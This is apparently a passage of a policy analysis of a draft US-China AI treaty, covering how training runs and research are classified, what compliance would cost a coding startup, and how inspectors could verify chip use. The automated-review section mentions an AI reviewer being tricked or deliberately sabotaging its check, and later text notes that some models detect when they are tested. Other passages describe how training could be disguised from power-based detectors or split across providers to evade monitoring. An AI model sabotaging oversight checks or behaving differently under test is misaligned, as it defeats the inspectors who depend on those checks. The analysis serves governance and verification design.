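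The methods raise a separate problem because they may also improve models built for other purposes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a new way to correct a single mistake in a long task. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, software inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. The hint makes better choices more likely, and Cursor then trains the model to make those choices without it. This method isn't specific to programming, so it might improve any model that uses tools. Whether it "significantly" raises general capability, as the MIRI draft requires for restricted research, is a matter of opinion until somebody measures it. The earlier text published by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would restrict the method even if the gain were small, because that text covers any improvement in capability.

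The whitelist would have to be detailed enough to cover even small technical changes. Cursor trained parts of Composer 2 with four-bit numbers to save computation. It found that the standard format made reinforcement learning unstable, so it changed how the format scales numbers. An inspector might consider this ordinary engineering or a new technique that needs approval. If the whitelist approved families of methods and stated how far a company could vary them, engineers would not have to wait for a ruling on every adjustment.

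An assessor also needs proof of which model a company started from. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi, and VentureBeat reports that an outside developer found the base model's name within hours by intercepting the product's network traffic. Under a treaty, companies would have a strong reason to hide an old base model, because a new model's first run has a ceiling ten times higher. Inspectors could ask for a copy of the model from the start of the run. A new model starts with random parameters and can't yet predict text, while a retrained one predicts it well from the first step.

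SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the product Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the larger model would take 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, at least 200 times the ceiling for a new model. The same business could lawfully sell one coding model and be forbidden to finish the next, so sorting whole companies instead of activities would give the wrong answer here.

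### A company that makes inference faster

Fireworks AI hosts open-weight models for other businesses and works on making them run faster. Serving an existing model does not change its parameters, so this work is permitted, with monitoring of any large cluster. Its research on cheaper inference is probably permitted too, unless officials follow the draft's stricter commentary. A clause permitting inference research unless it also cuts the cost of training would protect most of these companies.

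But an inference company can take part in another company's training run. Moonshot said in a statement (reproduced in Willison 2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' "hosted RL and inference platform". When Cursor trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning, Fireworks ran the model on programming tasks, and Cursor used the resulting attempts to update the model's parameters. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the interviewer says Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks spent several months "moonlighting at Cursor" to support the infrastructure.

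An assessor who looked only at Fireworks' computers would see inference and miss that the output was part of a training run far above the limit. Counting the output as part of the run fits the treaty's purpose better, and the treaty could do this by making any company that knowingly generates data for a run partly responsible for getting it approved. The rule would cover only companies that do so knowingly, because a hosting company can't always tell whether a customer is saving the outputs to train on.

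The location of the chips is just as hard to judge. After each update, Cursor uploaded the changes, a file of only a few gigabytes, to cloud storage. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the file and rebuilt the model, so they needed no direct connection to the training cluster. At about four bits per parameter, a copy of the model takes up roughly 600 GB of memory, less than half of what an unmonitored cluster may have. Somebody could therefore generate attempts at many small sites. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they "are networked to perform workloads together", which an assessor might or might not apply to sites that only exchange files. Changing the wording to "chips that contribute to the same training run" would cover those sites however the data travels.

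Making inference faster can also involve training. Cursor added layers to Composer 2 that predict several tokens ahead for the main model to check, and it trained these layers to imitate the main model. Suppose an inference company does the same for an old model with 32 billion active parameters, using one billion new parameters and 200 billion tokens. Training the new layers takes 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and running the old model to generate the examples takes another 1.3 × 10^22. The project needs approval only if the computation for running the old model is counted. The clause on generated training data could cover this case if it also included the computation for running a teacher model.

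### A former frontier laboratory

A laboratory that stopped all training and only served its existing models would be doing permitted work, but would face closer supervision than almost any other company. Scher and colleagues expect data centres that once trained frontier models to need more monitoring, because they are the best equipped to do it again. If the technical body decided that its methods could not rule out prohibited use, the laboratory would have to switch the chips off and could lose its income without having broken any rule.

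The United States and China could also place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, a group that includes former AI research organisations, and interview people who had worked on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. The draft doesn't specify when an organisation stops being high-risk. After ten years of only serving old models, a laboratory might fairly argue that it was an ordinary hosting company, while an inspector might reply that it still had the chips and some of the people. A fixed review date with published criteria would give both sides a basis for settling the question.

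Few laboratories would stop training completely, since customers would expect corrections and newer information. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a laboratory could train on about 17 billion tokens without approval and about 170 billion with it. These amounts are ample for fixing a fault or teaching the model to refuse to help with a new kind of scam, but thoroughly updating its knowledge could take more.

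The dispute with the most at stake would probably be over a model that was unfinished when the agreement took effect. Suppose a laboratory has completed 8 × 10^24 FLOP of a run planned for 10^25. If the saved model counts as "created before this Agreement entered into force", the laboratory may add another 10^23 FLOP and sell the result. If it doesn't, the laboratory has an illegal run in progress and might have to abandon the model. The draft supports either reading. The more generous one would encourage every laboratory to start the largest run it could before the deadline. Drafters could prevent this by treating a model as existing only if a company had put it into service, or registered it with its government, by a date before the negotiations became public.

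## How a company would show that it complies

A company that has classified its work correctly still has to convince inspectors. Suppose the coding startup, which fine-tunes an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, has twelve employees, rents all its chips from a cloud provider, and does only small training runs in its first year. In the second year it plans to train on 100 billion tokens, which would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is above the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP but well below the post-training limit of 10^23.

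### Records for small runs

The startup would file nothing in its first year, because the draft requires no approval or oversight for runs below the Monitored Threshold. Its cloud provider might still have to report on it. Scher and colleagues list methods for monitoring large clusters, including having the operator declare its workloads and rerunning some to check the declarations. Inspectors could therefore come across one of the startup's runs and ask about it.

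If inspectors suspected that the run had exceeded a limit, the startup would need evidence of the run's size. The draft does not specify what records to keep for small runs. A sensible file would include the name of the starting model, the number of parameters and tokens, the chips and hours used, and a copy of the code. It would also record the computation used to generate training data and a running total of computation for each model, because inspectors might count both. Training software already logs much of this, so keeping the file would take little extra work.

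The file should also explain the purpose of each experiment, because the research rules apply to runs of any size. A note written before the experiment is much better evidence than one written after inspectors ask.

It is harder to prove that there were no other runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a developer accounts for every workload and shows that they add up to the full capacity of its chips. A startup that only rents chips could do a simple version with its bills. Suppose it paid for 3,000 H100-hours (one H100 running for an hour) and can account for 2,950 from its records. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the unexplained 50 hours would allow about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 2% of the Monitored Threshold.

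### Getting a larger run approved

The startup's government must report the second-year run to the technical body before the run can begin. The startup would have to supply all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The estimate is the easiest of these to supply, although a cautious company would give its highest credible figure.

The technical body's staff would examine the data under supervision, either at the data centre or through a secure connection. The draft requires a log of who looked at what, and protections against copying. If the staff can't see enough, the body may refuse the run. If the startup's training data includes customers' private code, it would need those customers' permission to show the code to the staff, or would have to train without it.

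The startup also can't supply the data used to train the open-weight model it downloaded. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a company building on someone else's model usually documents only the parts it controls, such as its fine-tuning data. The MIRI draft probably works the same way, because the report covers a particular run, but an inspector could read "all training data" more broadly. Drafters should limit the phrase to data used in that run.

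Next, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code uses only methods on the technique whitelist. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or require changes. The draft sets no deadline for their answer.

Engineers often adjust a run after it starts, for example when the model stops improving. The technical body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the startup would report each one it made. The startup should therefore ask for permission to vary settings such as the learning rate (how far each step changes the parameters) and the mix of training data. The draft does not explain how to get approval for a change outside the agreed set.

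During the run, the technical body could monitor progress and ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). If it saw worrying abilities or behaviour, it could order a pause until it considered the run safe. The order could cover a "class of training runs", so the startup might have to stop because of something inspectors saw at another company. The draft has no maximum length for a pause and no provision for compensation.

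The startup would have to hand over the finished model on request, and the technical body could test it. Under the draft, the body would use these tests to decide whether the treaty's limits need changing. Release would not depend on them, so the startup could start selling its new product before the tests were complete. A fixed waiting period of perhaps two weeks would give the body time to find a serious problem and the startup a release date to plan around.

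### Measures for firms close to frontier work

Approving a training run doesn't reveal whether engineers have discovered a restricted method in smaller experiments. Scher's June 2026 catalogue proposes further checks for "high-risk organizations", meaning companies that have the skills and resources for restricted research or whose legitimate work resembles it. These companies would have to declare themselves, and Scher sets no minimum size. The coding startup might qualify once it began developing its own training methods, but a company that only writes software around a rented model almost certainly would not.

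A high-risk company would first register its research plans with the authorities. This would prevent some accidental violations, and anyone caught doing unregistered work could not easily claim to have been confused about the rules. The company would have to fill out a form and wait for each project, though Scher thinks software could do much of the screening. Registration fails when research produces unexpected results. For example, a project meant to reduce mistakes in using software tools might produce a better way to train any model. A dishonest company could also leave its real project off the form.

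An AI system could review all the engineers' code as they work, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. It would report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not need to see the rest. Many programmers already use AI reviewers to find bugs, so the running cost might be modest, though engineers would lose time to false alarms. A clean result means that the AI recognised nothing restricted in the code it received, so outsiders would have to confirm that it received all the code. Scher also warns that somebody might trick the AI, or that it might lack the necessary skill or deliberately sabotage the check. Scher still considers automated methods the best option for declared organisations, partly because they can protect privacy.

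A much cheaper measure is to have employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, periodically sign statements that no restricted research is under way or planned. Scher's model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Having to sign would give employees a reason to ask what their colleagues were doing. But an employee who didn't know about a secret project could sign honestly, and Scher expects the measure to fail against a highly competent adversary. A startup with fewer than five employees also could not provide five signatures.

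Inspectors could also request records such as meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and compare them with the products the company released. The main burden on the company would be the time spent filing. The weakness is that the company writes the records itself. A cryptographically signed ledger would make old entries hard to alter, but it would not reveal work that nobody entered.

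A resident auditor, who works at the company full time, would provide stronger evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The MIRI draft would place American and Chinese auditors at selected organisations, including projects that are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research". At the coding startup, one auditor from each country would mean one for every six employees. The auditors could still miss an experiment that someone ran at home. Scher suggests monitoring software on work devices and, if that is not enough, secure offices without personal devices. However, few startups would find many recruits willing to work that way.

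A high-risk company would submit each paper for review before publishing it. The review would keep restricted methods out of the literature if reviewers could recognise them, but it would delay publication, and researchers who develop their code in public would have to stop. It would not address valuable methods that the company kept secret, and commercial companies would often prefer to keep such methods secret.

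The last check is to test the company's models for gains that its declared computing power and methods can't explain. This depends less on the company's honesty about how it works, though inspectors need access to the models. Researchers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities from what went into it, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats an unexpected result as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of a violation. A startup with unusually good data, for example, might show unexplained gains without having broken the rules.

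For a company of twelve people, the most reasonable combination is probably registration, automated code review and supplying records on request. Inspectors could reserve resident auditors for large laboratories and companies with unexplained results.

### What compliance would cost a startup

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the second-year run would take about 5,100 H100-hours, or a little over three days on 64 chips. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $15,000. Holding the chips idle while inspectors decided would cost another $4,600 a day, so a four-day delay would cost more than the training. The startup could wait for approval before reserving chips, but it might then have to wait again until chips were available.

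The United States and China would initially pay for the technical body, since the draft funds it through contributions from members of its Executive Council. The startup's own burden would be mostly staff time, legal advice and delay. One advantage of renting computing power is that the inspectors would be based at the cloud provider's data centre and could handle runs for many customers there.

Private audits would be far more expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and roughly estimates the cost.

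| Level | Estimated cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat |

These audits cover a company's safety and security practices, which is much more work than checking one training run. But if a treaty made small companies pay for similar audits, even the cheapest would cost 20 times as much as the startup's computing. A more expensive audit might still not satisfy a suspicious government. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China may need the fourth level, which they consider infeasible today.

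The startup may worry more about its trade secrets than about the money. American companies would have to show their training code to Chinese inspectors, and Chinese companies would have to show theirs to American inspectors. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they can remember what they read. Another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, including reports and declarations, to both governments unfiltered. Read literally, this would send the startup's code to Beijing despite the protections in the article on training. The drafters should exempt code and data from this requirement, so that the governments receive only the conclusions.

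Practices used in mergers offer a partial solution. Buyers often examine a target's secrets in a "clean room", an isolated workspace, and use a "clean team" whose members stay out of decisions where the information would give them an advantage. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI audits, along with a waiting period before auditors can take jobs in the industry. Each government would have to enforce that waiting period against its own inspectors, and a startup would have little chance of proving that an inspector had broken it.

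### Certificates from cloud providers

Cloud providers already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how providers could use these records to report computing use. A provider would estimate each customer's total FLOP from its chips and running time, check the estimate against the customer's bills, and send the totals to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed the system for export controls but think such methods could also support an international agreement.

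For the smallest companies, a certificate like this could be enough to show compliance. If it showed that a startup had rented 1,000 H100-hours in six months, the startup could have used at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP on those chips, even at their top speed, which is too little for a run above the Monitored Threshold. The provider would not need to know about the startup's code or data. Its figures would also be fairly trustworthy, because a provider that under-reported a customer's use would have to hide the income too.

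The certificate becomes less useful once the startup has paying customers. Running its product on 16 H100s for six months would use about 70,000 H100-hours. If the provider assumed that the chips ran at half their top speed, it would report 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 25 times the Monitored Threshold, even if the startup had trained nothing. Inspectors would need some way to tell training from inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that sign their own measurements of a training run, which would help.

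A company could also divide its work between several providers so that each saw only a small customer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises inspectors to assume that many apparently separate customers might be working for one organisation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud, but shell companies could hide a common owner. They rate the method's effectiveness as "medium", which means that it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated company could evade it. It would also miss any small, unmonitored cluster in the startup's own office.

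No American law yet requires such certificates. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, although Congress was considering a bill to allow such regulation. Providers could offer the certificates voluntarily, and startups would have a good reason to ask for them.

### Rulings in advance and safe harbours

The startup could avoid some of the risk by asking the Research Controls division for a ruling before it spends money, but the draft doesn't make these rulings binding. A useful ruling would describe the planned work, protect the startup as long as it kept to that description, and be issued by a fixed date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit certificates list the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. The same approach would suit rulings, so the startup would need a new one if it switched to a new training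 method.

Rulings take officials' time, so a safe harbour would be better for routine cases. Inspectors could presume that a company was complying if it met these conditions:

- It rents all its AI chips from providers that certify usage.
- It trains with less than 5 × 10^21 FLOP a year in total.
- It uses only training methods published before the agreement.
- It keeps the records described above for a fixed number of years.

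The figure is only an example, set at half the Monitored Threshold to leave room for errors. Evidence of hidden chips or false records would end the protection. A company outside the safe harbour would not be breaking any rule, but inspectors could ask it more questions.

Governments may hesitate to give firm protection because companies could restructure their operations to qualify for it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does not go that far. Companies can use the code to demonstrate that they meet their legal duties, but Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". That may be acceptable when the usual penalty is a fine, but a startup facing prison sentences or forced closure would need more certainty.

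### How the burden compares with EU paperwork

Developers of general-purpose models already do some of this work for the EU. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, which according to The Decoder covers a model's architecture, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. Mondaq reports that the form also covers computing resources and that companies must keep the documentation for at least ten years.

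| | EU documentation form | MIRI draft's report on a run |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | General-purpose models | Any run above 10^22 FLOP |
| Training data | A description of the sources | All of it, under supervision |
| Training code | A description of the methods | All of it |
| Who receives it | Companies that build on the model, and regulators on request | The technical body, which informs the United States and China |
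| Permission to train | Not needed | Needed from both countries |

A company that had filled in the EU form would have a good start on the MIRI report, but the hardest parts would remain. On the EU form, the company can describe its data sources without revealing a customer's code, and it can keep working while it fills in the form. A run above the Monitored Threshold, however, can't begin until inspectors approve it.

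The coding startup would probably not need the EU form for its second-year run, which should fall well below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models. Open-source developers are also partly exempt. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that these developers need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data if their models pose no systemic risk.

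Documentation duties may produce little evidence that inspectors can use. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and found only about 1,500 records that mentioned the AI Act among more than four million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million logged changes. Most of the statements about compliance explained who was responsible rather than how anyone had complied. These findings suggest that a treaty needs to specify the evidence companies must provide. They don't prove widespread violations, because companies can comply without mentioning the law and many models on the site fall outside it.

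Software could help companies with the simpler questions. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that many automated checkers can help classify a system but do not help a company produce evidence. A treaty body could offer a calculator that totals a startup's training runs and warns the startup when it approaches a limit. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the startup had entered every run.

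### Whether these duties favour large companies

Critics of AI regulation often object that large companies can absorb its costs more easily than small ones. Under the MIRI draft, a large company could keep a permanent team to prepare reports and deal with inspectors, while at a startup the same work might take an engineer away from the product for weeks. A large company could also train one model while another waited for approval. A startup might have only one product, so a long delay could put it out of business.

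Supporters can argue that most startups would never file a report. Companies that only rent a model do no training, and the coding startup's first-year runs were all too small to need approval. The largest laboratories would lose the right to train new frontier models and would face the closest supervision. This argument is convincing for ordinary product companies, but it is based on typical run sizes, not a count of startups.

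It works less well for the small companies most likely to challenge the large ones. These companies retrain open models heavily or invent their own training methods, so they would need approvals and might count as high-risk. Even if approvals were free and instant, the ceiling on new models would still protect the owners of the best existing models from new competitors.

Drafters could still reduce the unfairness by offering small companies free advance rulings, the safe harbour described above, and decisions on routine runs by a set deadline. If they let companies below a certain size skip the reports, a large laboratory could move its training into a small subsidiary. Any exemption should therefore depend on the amount of computation, added up across companies with the same owner.

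## Telling permitted from prohibited use of AI chips

Neither a company's records nor a cloud provider's bills can prove whether chips were used for a month to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, enough for 25 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit for new models.

The draft treaty lets a country keep using its AI chips as long as inspectors can confirm that the work is permitted, a process researchers call chip-use verification. Verification would apply to every covered chip cluster, meaning any above 16 H100-equivalents. Governments could avoid the need for it by destroying the chips or switching them off, but then nobody could run existing models.

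### Physical signs of training

To answer a question, chips run the text through the model, a step called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, and an update, which makes the changes. Because of these extra operations, training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

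A large training run also needs far more communication between chips than serving customers does. Thousands of chips each process different data, then combine their corrections to the model before the next step. For a model with 30 billion parameters, one set of corrections in 16-bit numbers takes up 60 GB. When serving customers, a large model may also need several chips to answer a question, and those chips exchange a lot of data, but separate groups of chips exchange little with one another.

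The chips in a training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports published measurements in which calculating takes up 55–80% of each cycle and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Inference usually has no steady rhythm because customers' requests start and finish at irregular times.

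Training also usually needs more memory than inference. With one common method, each parameter takes about 16 bytes during training but two during inference with 16-bit numbers, so the coding startup's model would need about 480 GB instead of 60 GB. Memory use is weaker evidence than the power rhythm, because a busy service also fills its memory with customers' conversations, and training a small adapter needs much less memory than training the whole model.

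### Six layers of verification

No single measurement is likely to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters, which inspectors would combine with re-running some of the declared work. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

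Each layer is meant to be enough on its own to verify that work is declared accurately and is permitted, that declared data centres do nothing else, and that there are no large hidden data centres. A government could then lose confidence in one layer and still have the others. The layers that rely on people are currently the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

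The layers also suit a treaty with much higher limits than the MIRI draft's. Baker and colleagues designed them for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's ceiling for new models and a thousand times its Monitored Threshold. Methods that rely on samples and estimates may be unable to tell a small violation from ordinary error.

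### Measuring power and chip activity

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, inference, and other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their software was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a chip was training, and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. For undisguised work, accuracy stayed above 99% on types of chip the researchers had left out when building the software.

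The software's accuracy fell, sometimes sharply, when the researchers disguised training in ways it had not encountered. But the software still detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran across several chips, which is encouraging because prohibited runs need many chips. The largest machines in the study had eight chips, so the result may not hold for a cluster of thousands.

The readings come from the chip, so they are useful only if its owner can't falsify them. An outside sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The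 weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because the chip is then mostly moving data in and out of memory and its power signal becomes quieter. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence at the site.

A meter on a building's power supply would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a whole data centre and wrote software to track the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. From five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, it still detected 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried, and in small tests that disguise nearly doubled the computation training needed. These results are promising, but the researchers designed the inference half of the simulation themselves and have not checked it against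 a real data centre. Some bulk inference also has a regular rhythm and could trigger a false alarm.

Another approach is to record what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small language model. The software found all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a data centre of 10,000 did the same, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine evidence from many chips before acting. The method also needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and probably repeat it when the operator introduced a new model.

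Recognising training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone set only a loose limit on hidden computation, and that re-running the declared work makes it much tighter.

### Re-running declared work

A data centre's operator would declare every job, including the model, code and data it used. Inspectors would choose a sample of jobs to rerun. If the results matched, the declarations would probably be accurate. The inspectors could then use compute accounting to check whether the declared jobs left enough chip-hours for a prohibited run.

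The operator of a large data centre would have to account for its computing capacity very precisely. If the operator of 10,000 H100s accounted for 99% of a month's capacity, the remaining 1% would still allow about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the MIRI draft's post-training limit. To rule out an unapproved run above the Monitored Threshold, the operator would have to account for about 99.96%, which is difficult because chips regularly fail or sit idle.

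Neither government would want to run its companies' models on a computer that the other could read. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that both sides have secured. It would take in large amounts of data but release only a short answer, such as pass or fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

Inference is also hard to repeat exactly, because small differences in rounding can change a model's answer. Inspectors would need to fix the software settings or accept some variation. The operator would have to store customers' questions until the inspectors had chosen their sample. A law firm might object to that even if nobody ever read the questions.

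### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting how much data chips can exchange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to and from customers, but not the corrections that training requires.

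Limiting connection speed could make training impractically slow while still allowing an AI service to run. As a rough example, a service that generates 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 0.4 MB a second. At that speed, transferring the 60 GB of corrections for a single training step would take about 42 hours. Even a connection ten times faster would take about four hours, while an ordinary training step takes around a second.

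The limit does not restrict training within the group. At Scher and colleagues' assumed speed, 128 H100s would reach the Monitored Threshold in about 22 hours and the post-training limit in nine days. Groups of that size therefore suit a treaty that targets much larger runs. The MIRI draft would need either additional checks within each group or much smaller groups, such as the groups of 16 H100s it already leaves unmonitored.

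This approach requires only minor changes to existing technology, and nobody has to look at a company's code or its customers' data. It would become less effective if researchers found better ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts research on decentralised training. It would also be a problem for companies that generate video, because their products send out much more data than text services do.

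### Secure hardware in and around chips

Chips with secure boot start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed log of what the chip does. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test AI safety confidentially. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break into the current versions.

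Inspectors could instead attach a separate secure processor to each chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how such processors could issue receipts proving that none of a company's jobs contributed to a training run above a limit, without disclosing the jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years for on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable government.

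Network taps, which intercept traffic between chips, could show in detail what a cluster is doing. The traffic may include a model's parameters and customers' text, so inspectors would have to analyse it inside a secure system. The strongest versions would also require new hardware next to the chips.

The MIRI draft also permits mechanisms that let its Executive Council disable chips remotely if it can't verify how they are being used. This would make enforcement faster, but a mistake or an abuse of power could disrupt a country's AI services. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

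### Inspectors at the data centre

Inspectors could immediately start counting chips, sealing equipment, installing cameras and confirming that unused chips are switched off. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

A camera can't show what a chip is calculating, but inspectors on site can install power meters, check the cables between chips and protect the equipment from tampering. Many of the technical methods therefore depend on inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

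Access would be hardest at military and intelligence sites. The draft allows the most sensitive data centres to give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues accept that other operators might consider this unfair. Automated checks are also the least developed methods, and they would be relied on most where governments have the most to hide.

### Where training and inference overlap

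Reinforcement learning would be hard to detect even with a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference. Most of the computation can go to generating the model's attempts, and the classifier would correctly label the chips doing this, like those Fireworks ran for Cursor, as running inference.

To recognise the training run, inspectors would have to find out where the text went. They could require the operator to declare any text it saved for training, and the company doing the training to identify the source of its data. Re-running a sample of both jobs would help confirm the connection.

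Permitted fine-tuning can also be hard to distinguish from prohibited training. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would pick up training that a treaty allows, and that it could not measure a run's size. On 1,000 H100s, a run takes about 2.8 hours to reach the Monitored Threshold and nearly 12 days to reach the ceiling for new models. During the first 2.8 hours, a prohibited run could look exactly like one that needs no approval. Inspectors would need to know which model the company started from and how long the training continued. Saved copies of the model would help, because they could show whether one run began where another had ended.

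One solution would be to reserve parts of a data centre for inference. Any training there would be a violation, so a classifier that detects training would be enough to catch it, and inspectors could concentrate on the chips reserved for approved training. Companies would lose some flexibility because they could no longer use idle chips from one area for work in the other. The separation would also do little about reinforcement learning, because the text generation it involves would look normal in the inference area.

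*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and models gain more from running longer.

### Reviewing training code for new methods

Chip measurements are even less useful for enforcing the research rules, because two training runs can draw the same power even if only one uses a prohibited method. Scher points out that most realistic definitions of restricted research would not be easy to enforce by classifying chip activity.

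Reviewing the code would fill part of this gap. Companies would submit all the training code they run on monitored clusters, and reviewers would check whether it contained new methods that could improve frontier AI. People who had secretly developed such a method on a few hidden chips would probably want a large cluster to make full use of it, and most large clusters would be monitored. But the review would not prevent them from using the method on hidden chips.

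The MIRI draft requires inspectors to review code only for runs above the Monitored Threshold. Scher's proposal could extend to all training on monitored clusters, which would make it harder to test a prohibited method in small runs. But the review would also cover the coding startup's first-year runs, which need no approval under the draft. A reasonable compromise would be to have software review small runs afterwards, without delaying them.

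Inspectors would also need proof that the submitted code was the code that ran, which they could get by re-running part of the job. Reviewing the training data is harder. Researchers have proposed ways to confirm that a developer trained a model on particular data, but Scher thinks these methods need more work before inspectors could use them.

### What is ready, and what it would reveal

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades how ready the technology is for each method. It gives the highest grade to inspecting data centres and to a broad category of data-centre controls that includes connection limits and classifying work from outside measurements. Mechanisms built into chips get the lowest grade. The high grade seems too generous for classification, since much of the evidence comes from single chips and simulations. Scher's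 2026 paper lists chip-use verification among the methods that still need significant research.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | What it would reveal about customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are present and whether they are on | Ready | Very little |
| Power meters | Whether training is likely | Needs tests in real data centres | When a service is busy |
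| The chip's own readings | Whether the chip is training | Needs protection against false readings | Levels of activity, but no text |
| Connection limits | That separate groups are not training one model together | Needs minor changes to equipment | Nothing |
| Re-running jobs | That the declared work took place | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Their questions, inside a secure system |
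| Network taps | What passed between chips | Needs years of work | Potentially their text, inside a secure system |
| Mechanisms in chips | A detailed record of the chip's work | Two to five years for strong versions | Possibly only a pass or fail |
| Code review | Whether a run uses new methods | Needs reliable automated reviewers | Usually nothing, unless the review includes training data |

Very detailed power readings may raise privacy concerns, even though they contain no text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even users' text. A treaty could reduce this risk by using slower meters where they are good enough and by deleting the raw readings after inspectors check them.

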